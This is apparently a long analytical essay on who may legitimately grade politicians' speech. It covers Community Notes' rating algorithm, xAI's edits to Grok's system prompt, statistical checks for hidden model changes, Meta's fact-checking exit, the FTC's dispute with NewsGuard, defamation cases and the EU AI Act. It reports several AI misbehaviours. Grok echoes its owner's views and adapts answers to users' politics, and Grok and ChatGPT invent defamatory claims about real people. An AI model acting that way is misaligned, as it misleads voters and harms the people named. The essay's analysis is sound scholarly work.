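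The philosopher Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. On his account, power over others must serve a good purpose, follow proper procedures and belong to someone with a right to hold it. Lazar thinks the last two requirements can be very lenient when little is at stake, but become strict when someone uses power to govern, which means setting and enforcing the rules of an institution. The newspaper has little power over Ruiz in Lazar's sense, because she can answer back. The platform does have such power, and Lazar counts social media companies that police online speech among those who govern.

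The argument from free criticism therefore works for most of today's independent graders, including PolitiFact, the Dignity Index and America's Political Pulse. It is much weaker for X, which owns the network on which Grok and Community Notes judge people's posts. A publisher with that much power needs a further justification for its right to grade speech.

### Expertise

The most obvious basis for a grader's legitimacy is that it is better informed than its audience. Professional fact-checkers know where to find budget records, and a model can read all of them in seconds.

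In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others doesn't give anyone authority over them. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to make him eat it. Lazar likewise denies that competence alone gives anyone a right to exercise power.

Estlund's objection applies to a platform that uses its verdicts to decide how many people see a post, but not to a doctor who only gives advice or a newspaper that only publishes a verdict. Expertise also can't settle everything a grader has to judge. It can help to establish whether the state cut the flood budget, but no one is an expert on how much respect a senator owes her opponents in the way that an accountant is an expert on budgets.

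People often accept expert judgments they can't follow, such as a prescription for a drug that works for unknown reasons. Lazar says this is reasonable because trials have tested the drug, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A grader's publisher can test, at least roughly, whether the grader judges truth correctly, but a politician being graded has little reason to assume that the publisher wants what she wants.

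### Fair and open procedure

A publisher could instead argue that grading fairly gives it the right to grade. Lazar's standards for using power properly include clear rules that people know in advance, consistent treatment of similar cases, and limits on what the powerful may do. A grader could meet these standards by publishing its instructions and applying them to everyone.

A publisher can apply a bad rule consistently. The Pulse's instructions, for example, apply equally to every speaker, but they call for flagging anyone who calls a colleague a liar, even when the colleague did lie. Applying a rule fairly doesn't show that anyone had the right to choose it.

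Adding an independent panel doesn't fully solve this problem. Facebook created an Oversight Board to review its content decisions, but Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) argues that the Board lacks authority to govern because it exists only by Facebook's unilateral decision. He thinks such authority has to come from the community through democratic procedures. A newspaper governs nobody, so democratic authorization would be too much to ask of it, and a fair procedure may be enough. A platform also needs a fair procedure, but that doesn't settle who authorized it to grade speech.

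### Agreement across political camps

A grader might be legitimate if it published a verdict only when people who usually disagree with each other accept it, as Community Notes does. Scharpf traces the appeal of consensus to the Roman law maxim that someone who has consented can't complain of an injury.

X doesn't ask the volunteers who rate notes about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from their ratings, using a method that Twitter's researchers described in 2022, before the company became X (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*). A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

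predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(u) is how lenient this rater is. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f(u), matches the note's, f(n), with both placed on a single line. It is positive when they are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i(n), is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.

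The computer looks for the values that best fit all the ratings at once, so raters who judge notes alike end up close together on the line. It also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness (0.15) as for viewpoint (0.03). The model therefore attributes votes to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a note that divides the two sides gets a large viewpoint term and a small helpfulness term.

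Laprevotte (2026) writes in *Needs More Ratings* that a note is published only if i(n) is at least 0.40, f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some further conditions are met. He calculates that the penalty on helpfulness now has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that give the note no credit.

Suppose that 40 people rate each of two notes. The model has already placed left-leaning raters at −1 and right-leaning raters at +1, and it predicts a rating of 0.2 from each of them before considering the note itself. With the current penalties, the results are:

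| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" votes from the left | 14 of 20 | 36 of 36 |
| "Helpful" votes from the right | 14 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| All "helpful" votes | 70% | 90% |
| Viewpoint, f(n) | 0 | −0.54 |
| Helpfulness, i(n) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Result | Published | Not published |

Note B would have passed under the earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". It fails under the new rule because the model attributes most of the note's support to the raters' politics.

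The 2022 version of the system also screened raters by their records. It dropped anyone whose early ratings had matched notes' provisional results less than 66% of the time, then ran the calculation again. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove people who hold an unusual view for good reasons. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that such systems push minority raters towards the majority view.

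Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Republicans in particular found the new method's notes more helpful. But the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so some of the 41% reduction was probably luck, and in the next survey the reduction was 26%.

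### The cost of waiting for agreement

Scharpf warns that seeking consensus can prevent any effective solution. Laprevotte reports that X publishes 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta, which copied the system, publishes 6%. Wack and Warren sampled posts that someone had doubted enough to ask Grok about. Of these posts, 3.3% carried a note, and the figure was 2.7% for those about politics and government.

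Coverage is lowest on the subjects that divide people most. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. They also cite a 13-country study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that the system consistently did too little about polarising posts around recent elections.

Part of the shortfall comes from too few ratings rather than from politics. In the example, Note A would score only 0.35 if 20 people had rated it in the same proportions, so it would stay hidden until more people rated it. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every other main condition and found that about a third would pass if they kept attracting similar ratings, but many never do. He proposes publishing a note once its support is stronger, on eight measures, than that of several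 notes X has already published. On past data, his rule would have added 35,945 notes, which a broad sample of raters found about as helpful as the ones that only X's method published.

His analysis also shows that, oddly, a "helpful" vote can count against a note under the current method. Suppose two very lenient raters, one from each side, mark Note A "helpful". The model had predicted a rating of 0.9 from each of them, so their votes add little evidence of quality but raise the number of ratings over which the evidence is spread. The note's score falls from 0.408 to 0.396, which is below the threshold. The designers may accept this as a consequence of using a cautious formula, but it would be hard to justify to the note's author.

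Other unpublished notes reflect real disagreement, and not always between left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters also divide along a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely split left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the more divisive notes may have been worse notes. But if the second dimension is real, "agreement across camps" depends on which camps the designer decided to measure. X would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement on both dimensions, and more if it accepted agreement on either.

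Other problems would remain even if coverage improved. The more loyally a politician's supporters defend a false claim, the less likely it is to get a note, and this rewards politicians who can persuade their side to believe false claims. Both camps may also agree on something false, especially about a foreign enemy or an unpopular minority. The raters are unelected volunteers. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

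Cross-party agreement is still the best available basis for a platform's labels, because a politician can't easily dismiss a correction that people from her own side supported. But the lack of a note doesn't show that a post is accurate, and a platform could make this clear by stating when raters disagreed about a post or too few voted on it.

### Good results

A publisher might instead justify its grades by their results. If voters know more and politicians lie less, that could seem to be enough.

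de Jongh and Theuns (2017), in *Democratic legitimacy, desirability and deficit in EU governance*, reply that good performance makes a government desirable, not democratically legitimate. The same distinction applies to graders. Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly ran an excellent fact-checking site that made voters better informed. Voters could be glad to have the information and still object that a foreign government had no business refereeing their election.

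Results also can't give anyone the right to start grading, because they are known only afterward. The best evidence of benefit, the Italian experiment, comes from human fact-checkers, not an AI grader. Results matter more as a reason to stop grading. If a platform's labels leave voters worse informed, it should remove them, no matter how fair its procedure is or how many people agreed to it.

A publisher with real power over the speaker needs more than one ground for legitimacy. A platform would need cross-party agreement or something like it, fair procedures, and evidence that its labels help. An election authority should probably grade only claims about how to vote, such as polling dates and the documents voters must bring. It is responsible for those facts and can state them without judging anyone's politics.

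### What a graded politician is owed

Lazar's account of fair procedure includes due process. Someone who faces an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and to defend themselves. He also argues that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the public, because citizens can't authorise or restrain power that they can't see. An explanation is good enough if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to tell whether the decision was proper. For a grader, this suggests four duties, which should be stronger for a platform than for a small website.

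The first is notice. A few days before releasing an annual ranking, a publisher could send a politician's office the statements it had flagged. Waiting that long is impractical for a verdict on a viral post, and an office could use the warning to prepare an attack on the grader. Grok gives no notice, since its median reply appears 59 seconds after the question.

The politician also needs reasons. The model's own defence of its verdict isn't enough, since it may not describe what produced the verdict. Lazar's critics point out that people rationalise their decisions too. He answers that institutions can still show which rules they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows why this matters. An automated system sent thousands of people notices for supposed debts, and a lawsuit revealed that it had wrongly used an averaging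 rule to estimate their incomes. A grader should publish the passage, the rule, the evidence and the model version. Lazar would also require it to show whether the result is robust, so the publisher should say whether a small change in wording, or an equally good model, would have produced a different grade.

Current systems are better at giving reasons than at giving notice. PolitiFact publishes an article with each rating. X has released the code and data behind Community Notes for anyone to audit, and the Pulse's researchers have published their instructions. Bridge Grades' code let outsiders find a mistake in its formula. Grok does worst because most of its answers neither name nor link to a source.

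A politician should also be able to appeal a grade to someone who can overturn it. Rerunning the same model doesn't count as an appeal, because it will probably repeat the mistake. But appeals can introduce bias. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 100 statements from each party. One party has more staff and appeals 80 of its flags, while the other appeals 20. If every appeal succeeds, the first party is left with 20 wrong flags and the second with 80, although the model's errors were evenly split. The publisher can reduce this bias by having people check a random sample of the uncontested flags.

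Finally, a correction should be as visible as the mistake. If a false alarm affected a ranking, the publisher should recalculate the ranking and say so. Grok's corrections often aren't as visible, because a better answer to one user doesn't reach those who read the earlier one. The status of a Community Note can change as more ratings arrive, but Laprevotte explains that it locks permanently when the note is two weeks old, so later evidence can't change it.

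### One grader or many

Even a well-run grader may cause concern if everyone uses it. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, software that informs American courts' decisions on whether to detain defendants before trial. Before such tools, people could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. Now the head of one company can do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Control over many decisions can also amount to a great deal of power, even if each decision matters little.

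Suppose ten newspapers each employ a human fact-checker who wrongly calls 10% of accurate statements "false", and their mistakes are unrelated. An accurate statement checked by all ten has a 65% chance of at least one wrong verdict, but the chance that most of the ten are wrong is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten newspapers switch to one model with the same error rate, the average number of wrong verdicts stays the same. But now one accurate statement in ten gets a "false" from every newspaper, and its speaker has no favourable verdict to cite. If the model misreads a phrase she often uses, this will happen to her repeatedly.

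The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a similar argument about hiring and lending in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022). They think an arbitrary decision by one employer may wrong nobody, but an algorithm used across an industry can shut the same person out of every job for no good reason.

A shared model can also mislead voters. Suppose a voter thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and graders flag 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. After one "false" verdict, she should put the odds that the claim is false at 8 to 1. Three independent "false" verdicts would make the odds 512 to 1. If three websites use the same model and get the same output, the odds are still 8 to 1, but she may not know that the websites share a source. Graders already share sources on a small scale. Bridge Grades takes its counts of personal attacks from the Pulse.

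A single grader can apply one standard to everybody, researchers can test it thoroughly, and correcting an error fixes it everywhere. Several graders wouldn't be fully independent, since human fact-checkers read each other's work and different AI models can share mistakes. But if the average error is the same, one dominant grader is worse than several, because its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people and there is no second opinion to reveal them. A platform could reduce this risk by showing verdicts from several graders built on different models and telling users when the graders disagree.

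## Who controls the grader: owners, governments and courts

An owner can change a grader's verdicts by rewriting its instructions. A government can pressure the publisher or its customers, and a court can order the publisher to withdraw a statement or pay damages. Most documented cases involve Grok or people who rate the news, probably because few AI graders of politicians are large enough to attract such attention.

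### One line of instructions

Whenever someone tags Grok, the software puts the same standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question, so one edit can affect every later answer. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a line telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

Suppose a senator says her state cut its flood budget by a third. The best evidence is a newspaper investigation, and the governor's office denies the cut. Grok might normally answer "true", but with the new line it might discount the newspaper and call the claim disputed. It could do the same to any other claim based mainly on press reports. By Renault and colleagues' count, users sent Grok and Perplexity about 6,400 fact-checking requests a day in 2025. A line that changed 5% of the answers would alter about 320 verdicts a day.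 A newspaper owner who wanted the same result would have to persuade the editors, and any of them could resign or tell a rival paper.

Grok's instructions on political subjects changed several times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had acted without asking anyone, and said the company had reversed the change. While the instruction was in place, Grok could not fairly check claims about either man, although its answers on other subjects would have looked normal.

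After another change early on May 14, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in unrelated conversations. Neowin reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and said someone had bypassed its review process, but didn't say who. The company promised stricter reviews and published Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

Musk has also complained about particular answers. When Grok answered in June that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, he accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. When it gave misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)). According to PolitiFact, xAI updated Grok's instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling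 it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days Grok was generating praise for Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

The New York Times tested how xAI's edits to Grok's system prompt changed its answers by asking it 41 political survey questions under prompts used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

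The reporters changed only the instructions, so their test is good evidence that instructions can shift political answers within days. A business version of Grok without these instructions also gave more neutral answers. But some answers moved to the left, which suggests that an owner can't fully control the result. The test used survey questions, so it doesn't show how many verdicts on politicians' claims would have changed.

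### What outsiders can check

Published instructions let critics spot some changes, but not all. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it searched for Musk's views before answering contentious questions. The Decoder found no such instruction in the published prompt. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model could identify xAI as its maker and searched for the company's position. xAI then added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

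Behaviour can also change when a new model is released. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, using scripted users who differed only in their politics. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Comparing the two versions' average positions would not have revealed this change. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually can't tell whether such behaviour comes from training, instructions or a filter, so it may not have been deliberate. The study didn't test fact-checks, but if public fact-checks adapted in the same way, two people who asked about the same senator could get different verdicts.

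Grok now also helps decide which posts people see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's published recommendation code and found 13 places where it depends on something X left out, such as a model or a list of labels. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Grok contributes to both, and the release does not include its prompts for this work. A politician who reads Grok's reply about her post can't find out how Grok's assessment affected the post's audience.

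Outsiders can detect some hidden changes by asking the same questions repeatedly. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, collect two batches of answers, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the two batches are on average. Then they shuffle the answers between the batches many times and measure the similarity again:

p = shuffles in which the batches are no more similar than the real ones / all shuffles

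If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce batches as different as the real ones, p is 0.012, and the method reports a change. In a test with Grok 4's published prompt, the method detected all 37 cases in which Kröger and Barkett had added a conservative Christian outlook, with no false alarms in the 13 unchanged cases.

That was an easy test because the change was large. The method can also react to a typing error in the prompt, and it doesn't show which way the answers moved. A weekly check at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms a year. A simpler check for a grader would be to resubmit the same few hundred statements every week and count the changed verdicts for each party.

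### Meta ends its program

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying independent organisations to check posts in 2016. According to PolitiFact, one of those organisations, the fact-checkers chose and rated the claims, and Meta showed posts rated false to fewer people. Meta's rules exempted politicians' own posts.

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the fact-checkers had shown "too much political bias". Axios' *Meta eliminating fact-checking to combat "censorship"* (2025) also quotes his view that people should be able to say on Facebook whatever they can say on television or in Congress. The US program ended that April, and Meta replaced it with its own version of Community Notes.

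Kaplan's complaint about bias concerns the ratings, but his complaint about censorship concerns the reduced distribution of posts, which was Meta's own decision. Meta could have kept the labels without reducing distribution. It also gave no figures for how often the fact-checkers had been wrong about each party. But Meta was entitled to stop paying for a service it no longer wanted, and the fact-checkers could still publish on their own sites. They lost most of their reach on Meta's platforms because it had depended on a single customer.

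### The FTC and NewsGuard

NewsGuard is an American company that employs journalists to rate the reliability of news sites. It sells the ratings, partly to advertisers who want to avoid unreliable sites. Although it grades publishers rather than politicians, its dispute with the government shows how officials can put pressure on a grader. On May 20, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded records going back to NewsGuard's founding in 2018. NewsGuard (2026) said in its complaint to a federal court that the demand covered even reporters' notes, and accused FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson of punishing the company for its ratings.

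*Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, a ruling by Ferguson, gives the government's explanation. The FTC was investigating whether advertisers and their agencies had agreed with one another to withhold advertising from sites listed as unsuitable. A company may avoid a site on its own, but an agreement among competitors to boycott it can break the law. Ferguson noted that 16 similar demands to other organisations were outstanding and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. NewsGuard said its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising service, and Ferguson replied that every investigation costs its targets money.

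Critics reply that Ferguson had objected to the ratings themselves. According to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, he complained in December 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to left-leaning outlets. That remark concerns NewsGuard's opinions, and an unfair rating isn't an antitrust violation.

The FTC withdrew its demand on April 16, 2026, but it had already restricted NewsGuard's market. When it allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy a rival in 2025, it barred the merged company from using outside news ratings. R Street says that the first draft lacked this condition and that the FTC added it after a request from Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score. In April 2026 three more advertising agencies accepted similar terms, which bar them from directing advertisers' money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless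 an advertiser explicitly asks (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). FTC (2026) presented that settlement as ending collusion among the largest agencies.

These terms go further than a ban on collusion because they also cover an agency that, without conspiring with anyone, uses a rating for one client because it finds the rating accurate. The case that the restrictions are retaliatory is therefore fairly strong, although advertisers can still ask for the ratings. A federal judge refused to suspend the restrictions because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. An appeals court heard the case on October 6, 2026, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges also questioned the company's lawyer about harm.

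Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, had more success against a similar demand. A district judge blocked the demand in August 2025 after finding that the FTC had acted in retaliation, and an appeals court left that ruling in effect in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). An American grader that can afford the legal fees can therefore defend itself in court. Many graders of politicians have no advertising customers, but officials could apply similar pressure to the universities and foundations that support them.

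### Visas and federal contracts

In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners it says have censored speech that American law protects. In a December cable first reported by Reuters, the department told consular officers to examine whether applicants had worked in fields such as content moderation and fact-checking. Later that month it barred five Europeans, including Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, another service that rates news sites. The government says foreigners should not be able to suppress what Americans say. Critics answer that a fact-check adds speech without removing any, though that is less true when a platform hides the post because of it. The policy may deter foreign fact-checkers even if officials rarely apply it, because an applicant can't know how an officer will interpret her work.

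President Trump's order of July 23, 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. To justify this rule, the order cites models that changed the race of historical figures in pictures. Critics object that by singling out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, the government is taking a political position in the name of neutrality.

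The order doesn't apply to private graders, but a developer that wants federal contracts might adjust a model that graders also use. The order also lets sellers comply by disclosing ideological judgments in documents such as the system prompt, which could help graders' critics and other outsiders detect edits like xAI's.

### Finland screens its candidates

Before Finland's municipal elections of April 2017, a public body, the office of the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, worked with researchers, a software company and civil society groups on a system that searched candidates' public social media posts for hate speech. The system passed suspicious posts to people for review and didn't publish grades.

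Salla-Maaria Laaksonen and colleagues, some of whom took part in the trial, described it in "The Datafication of Hate" (2020). The system counted the words in each post, ignoring their order, and a classifier trained on human-labelled examples estimated how hateful the post was. It worked adequately, but the team had to reduce hate speech to a crude scale and to the presence of particular words. Participants had hoped a machine would be neutral and objective, and they became more critical after using it.

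Today's models would handle word order and context much better, but officials would still have to define hate speech and decide what to do about candidates who used it. The Finnish trial was less threatening than an official ranking would have been, because people reviewed the results and no scores were published. But a candidate who knows that a public authority is scanning her posts may avoid lawful but harsh criticism of minorities or immigration policy that some voters would want to hear before they decide.

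### When a verdict is defamatory

A politician who thinks a grade is false and damaging can sue for defamation. American courts first ask whether the statement asserts a fact that someone could prove false. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion doesn't protect it if it implies false facts, so "In my opinion, Hale took a bribe" is still a factual accusation.

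Most civility ratings are therefore fairly safe. A 3 on the Dignity Index, printed beside the passage, is a judgment that readers can reject. A made-up quotation is a factual claim, and so is a count of 60 personal attacks by a member whose record contains only ten. Truth verdicts are harder to classify. "False: Hale voted against the bill" is a claim the voting record could refute, while "half true" is mostly an opinion about how much an omission matters.

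Courts have tended to protect fact-checkers. The journalist John Stossel sued Meta and the organisation Science Feedback for labelling his climate videos "missing context" and "partly false". A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2022 because she considered the labels opinions, and held that calling the process a "fact-check" didn't make them factual claims. Delaware's courts also dismissed a suit by the commentator Candace Owens over fact-checks of her posts about COVID-19.

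This protection is awkward for fact-checkers, because readers value their verdicts as findings rather than opinions. It is strongest when the publisher shows the facts behind the verdict, so that readers can judge for themselves. Grok would often have a weaker defence, since most of its answers name no source.

Even if a verdict is a false statement of fact, an American politician who sues over it must usually prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew it was false or seriously doubted it. That rule, from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), is hard to apply when a model wrote the verdict and nobody read it before publication. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist hadn't believed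 the answer. A publisher that advertises its grader's accuracy could rely less on such warnings. A publisher might also know that some of its "false" verdicts are wrong without doubting any particular one, and it isn't clear that this would count as malice. Leaving a verdict online after seeing proof that it was wrong would be much riskier.

German law is stricter. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok falsely stated on X that Campact, a political campaign group, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. Such an injunction doesn't require proof of malice, so a politician who wants a correction more than damages may have a better chance in Germany.

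A lawsuit can also influence a model even if no court rules on it. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot. Meta settled that August and agreed to take his advice on political bias in its AI. Starbuck's complaint about the false statement was legitimate, but the settlement gave an activist from one political side a say in how the model treats politics, which other citizens didn't get.

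### The EU's category for election AI

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy tests. Point 8(b) of its Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for this category to December 2, 2027.

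The Act's wording gives some support for including public graders. Voters see the grades directly, and the text doesn't limit "influencing" to deception or manipulation. The Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from its provider's promotional material. The founders of America's Political Pulse hope that citizens will use its data when they vote, and a European provider that said the same about its grader would find it hard to deny that it intended to influence voting.

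However, a publisher can intend to inform voters without caring how they vote. The Act's preamble justifies the category by the danger of undue outside interference with the right to vote, and an accurate fact-check does not seem to fit that description. If any information that might affect a vote counted as influence, the category could cover a newspaper's AI summary of a debate. Freedom of expression is a good reason to read the category more narrowly.

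Even a system in one of the Annex's categories can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for people. A tool that finds claims for human fact-checkers might qualify. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, and EU law defines profiling to include automatically evaluating a person's reliability or behaviour. A grader that scores named politicians for honesty or civility seems to be profiling them.

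The law is probably best read as covering a grader built and promoted to guide voters, but not a general archive of fact-checks. Grok might then fall outside it because xAI offers it as a general assistant, even though *Asking Grok* found that 54.4% of the prompts people send it on X ask for fact-checks or context. A small nonprofit that openly said its grades were for voters could face heavier duties than xAI, whose model issues far more political verdicts.
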